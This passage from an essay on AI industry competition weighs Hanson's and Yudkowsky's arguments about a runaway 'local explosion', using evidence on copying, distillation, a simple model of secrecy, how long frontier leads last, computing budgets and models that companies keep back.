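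The second reader's objection matters more for a local explosion. Ideas spread easily, but a company that learns of a better method has to train a new model to benefit from it, which takes months and a lot of computing power.

### How far copying closes the gap

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can stay competitive by being more efficient. These developers can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or learn from the leaders' models.

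Companies short of chips don't obviously have an advantage in invention. The shortage may push them to take risks on unusual ideas, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has produced several good ones. But testing ideas also takes computing power, and some methods help more at a larger scale. Richer companies also pay more, with researchers early in their careers earning about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

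Other groups can copy an advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had released limited information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version took about a tenth as much computing power as o1, though Epoch's figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Just knowing that something can be done helps others reproduce it.

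Yet a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept making progress. Copying hasn't removed the need for research either. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. The leaders can also copy, since they read the same papers and can download the same open models.

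The third method, *distillation*, is training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights and doesn't have to match up the two models' internal concepts.

Developers have often trained other models on DeepSeek-R1's answers, a process called distillation. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with nearly as many active parameters scored 62 per cent, and one about 25 times smaller scored 34. The small model came closer to R1 on an easier mathematics test, scoring 84 per cent to R1's 97. Around 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil R1. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot,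 of training on Claude's answers.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models may do well on particular tests but less well in general, and they usually still need practice of their own to reason well in many settings. Considering all three methods together, Epoch AI doubts that developers with a tenth of the computing power can fully compete at the frontier. This is a problem for both Hanson and Yudkowsky, because spillover keeps rivals from falling far behind, but the company with the most computing power tends to stay in front.

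### The price of secrecy

A project that wants to keep its lead could stop selling its best work, but it would lose the revenue that Hanson thought it needed to grow. Other people may also stop sharing their work with a project that gives nothing back.

A simple model shows how the project's size affects this choice. Let s be its share of all the improvements that anyone makes in some period, and suppose it keeps them all to itself. Everyone else makes the remaining 1 − s, shares all of it among themselves, and publishes a fraction φ that the project can read. The project ends the period with s + φ(1 − s) and the others with 1 − s, so

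project's net gain on the rest = s − (1 − φ)(1 − s)

Suppose the world makes 1,000 improvements, and a project makes one of them and keeps it secret. If the others publish all of theirs, the project ends up with 1,000 improvements against their 999. If they withhold a tenth of theirs from it, it has about 900 and is 99 behind. A project that makes 300 of the improvements and keeps them secret would have 930 against the others' 700, even if they withheld a tenth of theirs.

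| Project's share of improvements (s) | Fraction the others publish (φ) | Net gain on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | +0.001 |
| 0.1% | 90% | −0.1 |
| 30% | 90% | +0.23 |
| 30% | 50% | −0.05 |

The smaller project gains from secrecy only if the others publish more than 99.9 per cent of what they find. A project with a 30 per cent share gains if the others publish more than about 57 per cent. Hanson's argument against secrecy is therefore very strong for a tiny project and fairly weak for a large one.

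The model leaves out money, so it understates what a project loses through secrecy. If a project with 30 per cent of the improvements gave up its customers and could then afford only enough staff and chips for 5 per cent, its gain of 0.23 would become a loss of about 0.05.

It also makes two unrealistic assumptions. The first is that everyone else shares fully among themselves, which understates the project's lead. If the others are seven companies with 10 per cent each, and each keeps a tenth of its improvements to itself, each ends up with 0.64, compared with the project's 0.93. The project is then further ahead of each rival than it was of all of them pooled.

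The second assumption, that nobody duplicates anybody else's work, favours the project. If rivals discover half of its improvements for themselves, the gain of 0.23 falls to 0.08. Leaks have the same effect, and the gain disappears once rivals have about 77 per cent of the project's improvements through rediscovery or leaks. Competitors followed o1 quickly, which suggests that rediscovery is common, at least for ideas that a public product reveals.

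Distillation makes the choice harder than Hanson described in 2014. At the time, a project gave away little by selling a finished program, because buyers could use it without learning how to make it. When a project sells a language model's answers, competitors may be able to train their own models on them.

### How long leads last

Models now lose first place quickly. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 led for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest run, at just over three months. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

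In some of those changes, a company overtook its own earlier model. Globaia, a website that presents Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes between companies, or about one every three months since GPT-4 lost the lead.

Changes of leader are evidence against a runaway leader, but they are weaker evidence about the size of the gaps than they seem. Two companies that take turns in the lead may both be far ahead of everyone else. A change of leader may also be little more than noise. In Epoch AI's table, models that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between February and April 2026 score within half a point of each other, while each score's uncertainty range is about ten points wide.

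*Open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, are a better guide to how far behind a determined imitator is. Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2, three days after Kimi came out.

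On this measure, the gap has widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI had earlier estimated it at three months and 7 points.

Other measures give different answers:

- On Artificial Analysis' index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But it scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60.
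- On a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
- *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for. The public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of the difference may come from outside hosting services that run open models badly.
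- Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that time was American.

The lag may also depend on the skill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on important benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents this as a sign of how fast an American lead can shrink. That may be right, but general benchmarks don't measure the cyber skills Amodei was talking about, so he could still have been right about those.

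None of these leads is long enough for a local explosion at the present pace. A company with a fifth of the industry's computers would need to be four times as productive as its rivals. With software doubling every six months, a four-month lead makes a project only about 1.6 times as productive, and an eight-month lead about 2.5 times.

The same four months would amount to a 16-fold lead if software became twice as good every month, unless rivals also learned to copy faster. AI may help them copy faster, but some delays are hard to shorten. If training a new model still takes three months, a competitor that copies a method on the day it appears will be three doublings behind when training ends.

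### Money and computers

The leaders have far more to spend than most of their competitors. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. We can't work out from these comparisons what share of the world's AI computing power any one company has. Epoch AI didn't have enough data to track even total computing budgets over time, so the 20 and 30 per cent in the examples above are illustrations, not estimates.

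Spending more on training doesn't reliably produce a better model, either. Epoch AI's estimates, some of them speculative, suggest that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Kimi came out less than six months later and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. xAI may have used over seven times as much computing power on Grok 4 as OpenAI used on GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored 147. Companies can waste their extra resources, and those that are behind can learn from what the leader has done.

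AI companies get much of their money from customers, as Hanson expected. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at over $65 billion a year and attributes its rise to coding and similar work that its models do for customers. Hanson's secretive UberTool company would have had almost none of this income, though it could have lived on investors' money for a while. AI companies also rely on investors now, because research costs more than they earn, but their investors can at least see products and growing sales.

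Relying on income from customers also exposes the leaders to cheap competition. Cloutier and colleagues think that the newest open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the jobs that made Anthropic rich. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. If customers move to open models for everyday work, the leaders will have less to spend on the next model, and their lead in ability could shrink.

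The largest cloud-computing companies can keep paying for longer. Their capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and the head of Zhipu has said that the gap between the two countries may be widening.

### Models that companies keep back

Hanson's trade-off assumes that a project either sells its improvements or hides them. But an AI company can do both by selling one model and keeping a better one for its own researchers, which gives it an income and a secret lead.

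There are signs that companies do this. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration involved unreleased models. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, says that leading companies explicitly hold back stronger internal models, and mentions reports of an unreleased OpenAI model called GPT-6.2 Astra. FutureSearch relies partly on rumours and leaks, so its evidence is much weaker than that of METR, which had access to Anthropic's data.

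Every lag in the previous comparisons is behind the best *public* model. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that is four months behind the public version is seven months behind what the company's own researchers have. At the present pace, those three months raise the company's advantage from 1.6 times to 2.2 times. If software doubled every month, they would raise it from 16 times to 128 times. But the company's closest rivals may also have unreleased models, so outsiders can't tell from public scores who is in front or by how much.

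Holding a model back also blocks distillation, because competitors can't collect answers from a model they can't use. Epoch AI expects leaders could protect themselves this way, or by selling their best models only to selected customers. A better internal model can also speed up the research that produces its successor. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and would probably grow within a few years.

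But a version of Hanson's trade-off still applies. Epoch AI finds that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A company that uses its chips to run a secret model for its researchers gives up money it could earn by using them to serve customers. Delaying a release also gives rivals a chance to win those customers first, and the company learns less about how the model performs in real jobs, knowledge that Reed considers essential for acquiring most skills. A company can bear these losses for a few months, but they would be much harder to bear for the years that a secret project might need at the present pace.

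Companies are also changing how much they publish, which changes φ in the model of secrecy. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, argued for open models in 2024, but in April 2026 the company released its Muse Spark model without the weights. Epoch AI noted that Meta still planned to offer open versions eventually. The Chinese company Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases. Baidu, another Chinese company, moved towards open models after DeepSeek succeeded with them. If most companies published less, a small secret project would fall behind quickly, but one with 30 per cent of the improvements could gain on the rest as long as φ stayed above 57 per cent.

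### Whether the leading projects are still tiny

Hanson's 2014 argument is about a project with "a tiny fraction of world resources", on the scale of the first nuclear weapon and rocket programmes. According to Epoch AI, American cloud companies are now building data centres on a larger scale than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. That is the scale of several companies combined, but single data centres will soon cost tens of billions of dollars each.

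Even these projects are small compared with the whole economy. The world produces over $110 trillion of goods and services a year, so Anthropic's $65 billion of revenue is about 0.06 per cent of it. To out-innovate everybody in every industry from that starting point, a project would need to be well over a thousand times as productive as the rest of the world. Hanson's description and his scepticism therefore still fit.

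The description doesn't fit AI research. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so each probably does a substantial part of the work at the frontier. Hanson expected firms to stay fairly small unless there was a special reason to be large. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* he listed legal reasons why technology companies get large, such as patent pools and the fixed cost of complying with regulations. The cost of training is a more basic reason. A company pays it once and can then serve millions of customers with the same model, so the training cost per customer is far lower for a company with many customers than for a small one.

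This weakens the fourth step of his argument, that a capable innovator needs more improvements than one project could produce. A company with thousands of staff, a large share of the best chips and an AI system that does much of its research can produce a great many improvements. The step still holds for the lone team in a basement that Yudkowsky used to describe.

His fifth step, that the rest of the world innovates too, holds up better. A large AI company depends on chipmakers, cloud providers and customers, many of which also deal with its competitors. In 2008, Hanson listed things that keep a winner from getting too far ahead. One was that firms need inputs from each other, so a winner's gains also go to its suppliers. When a leading company buys more chips, it helps pay for the factories that make better chips for everyone.

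But with so few companies at the frontier, a merger or a government takeover could change the outcome more than any discovery. In the model of secrecy, two companies that each had 30 per cent of the improvements would have 60 per cent if they pooled their work, and would then gain on everyone else even if nobody outside published anything.
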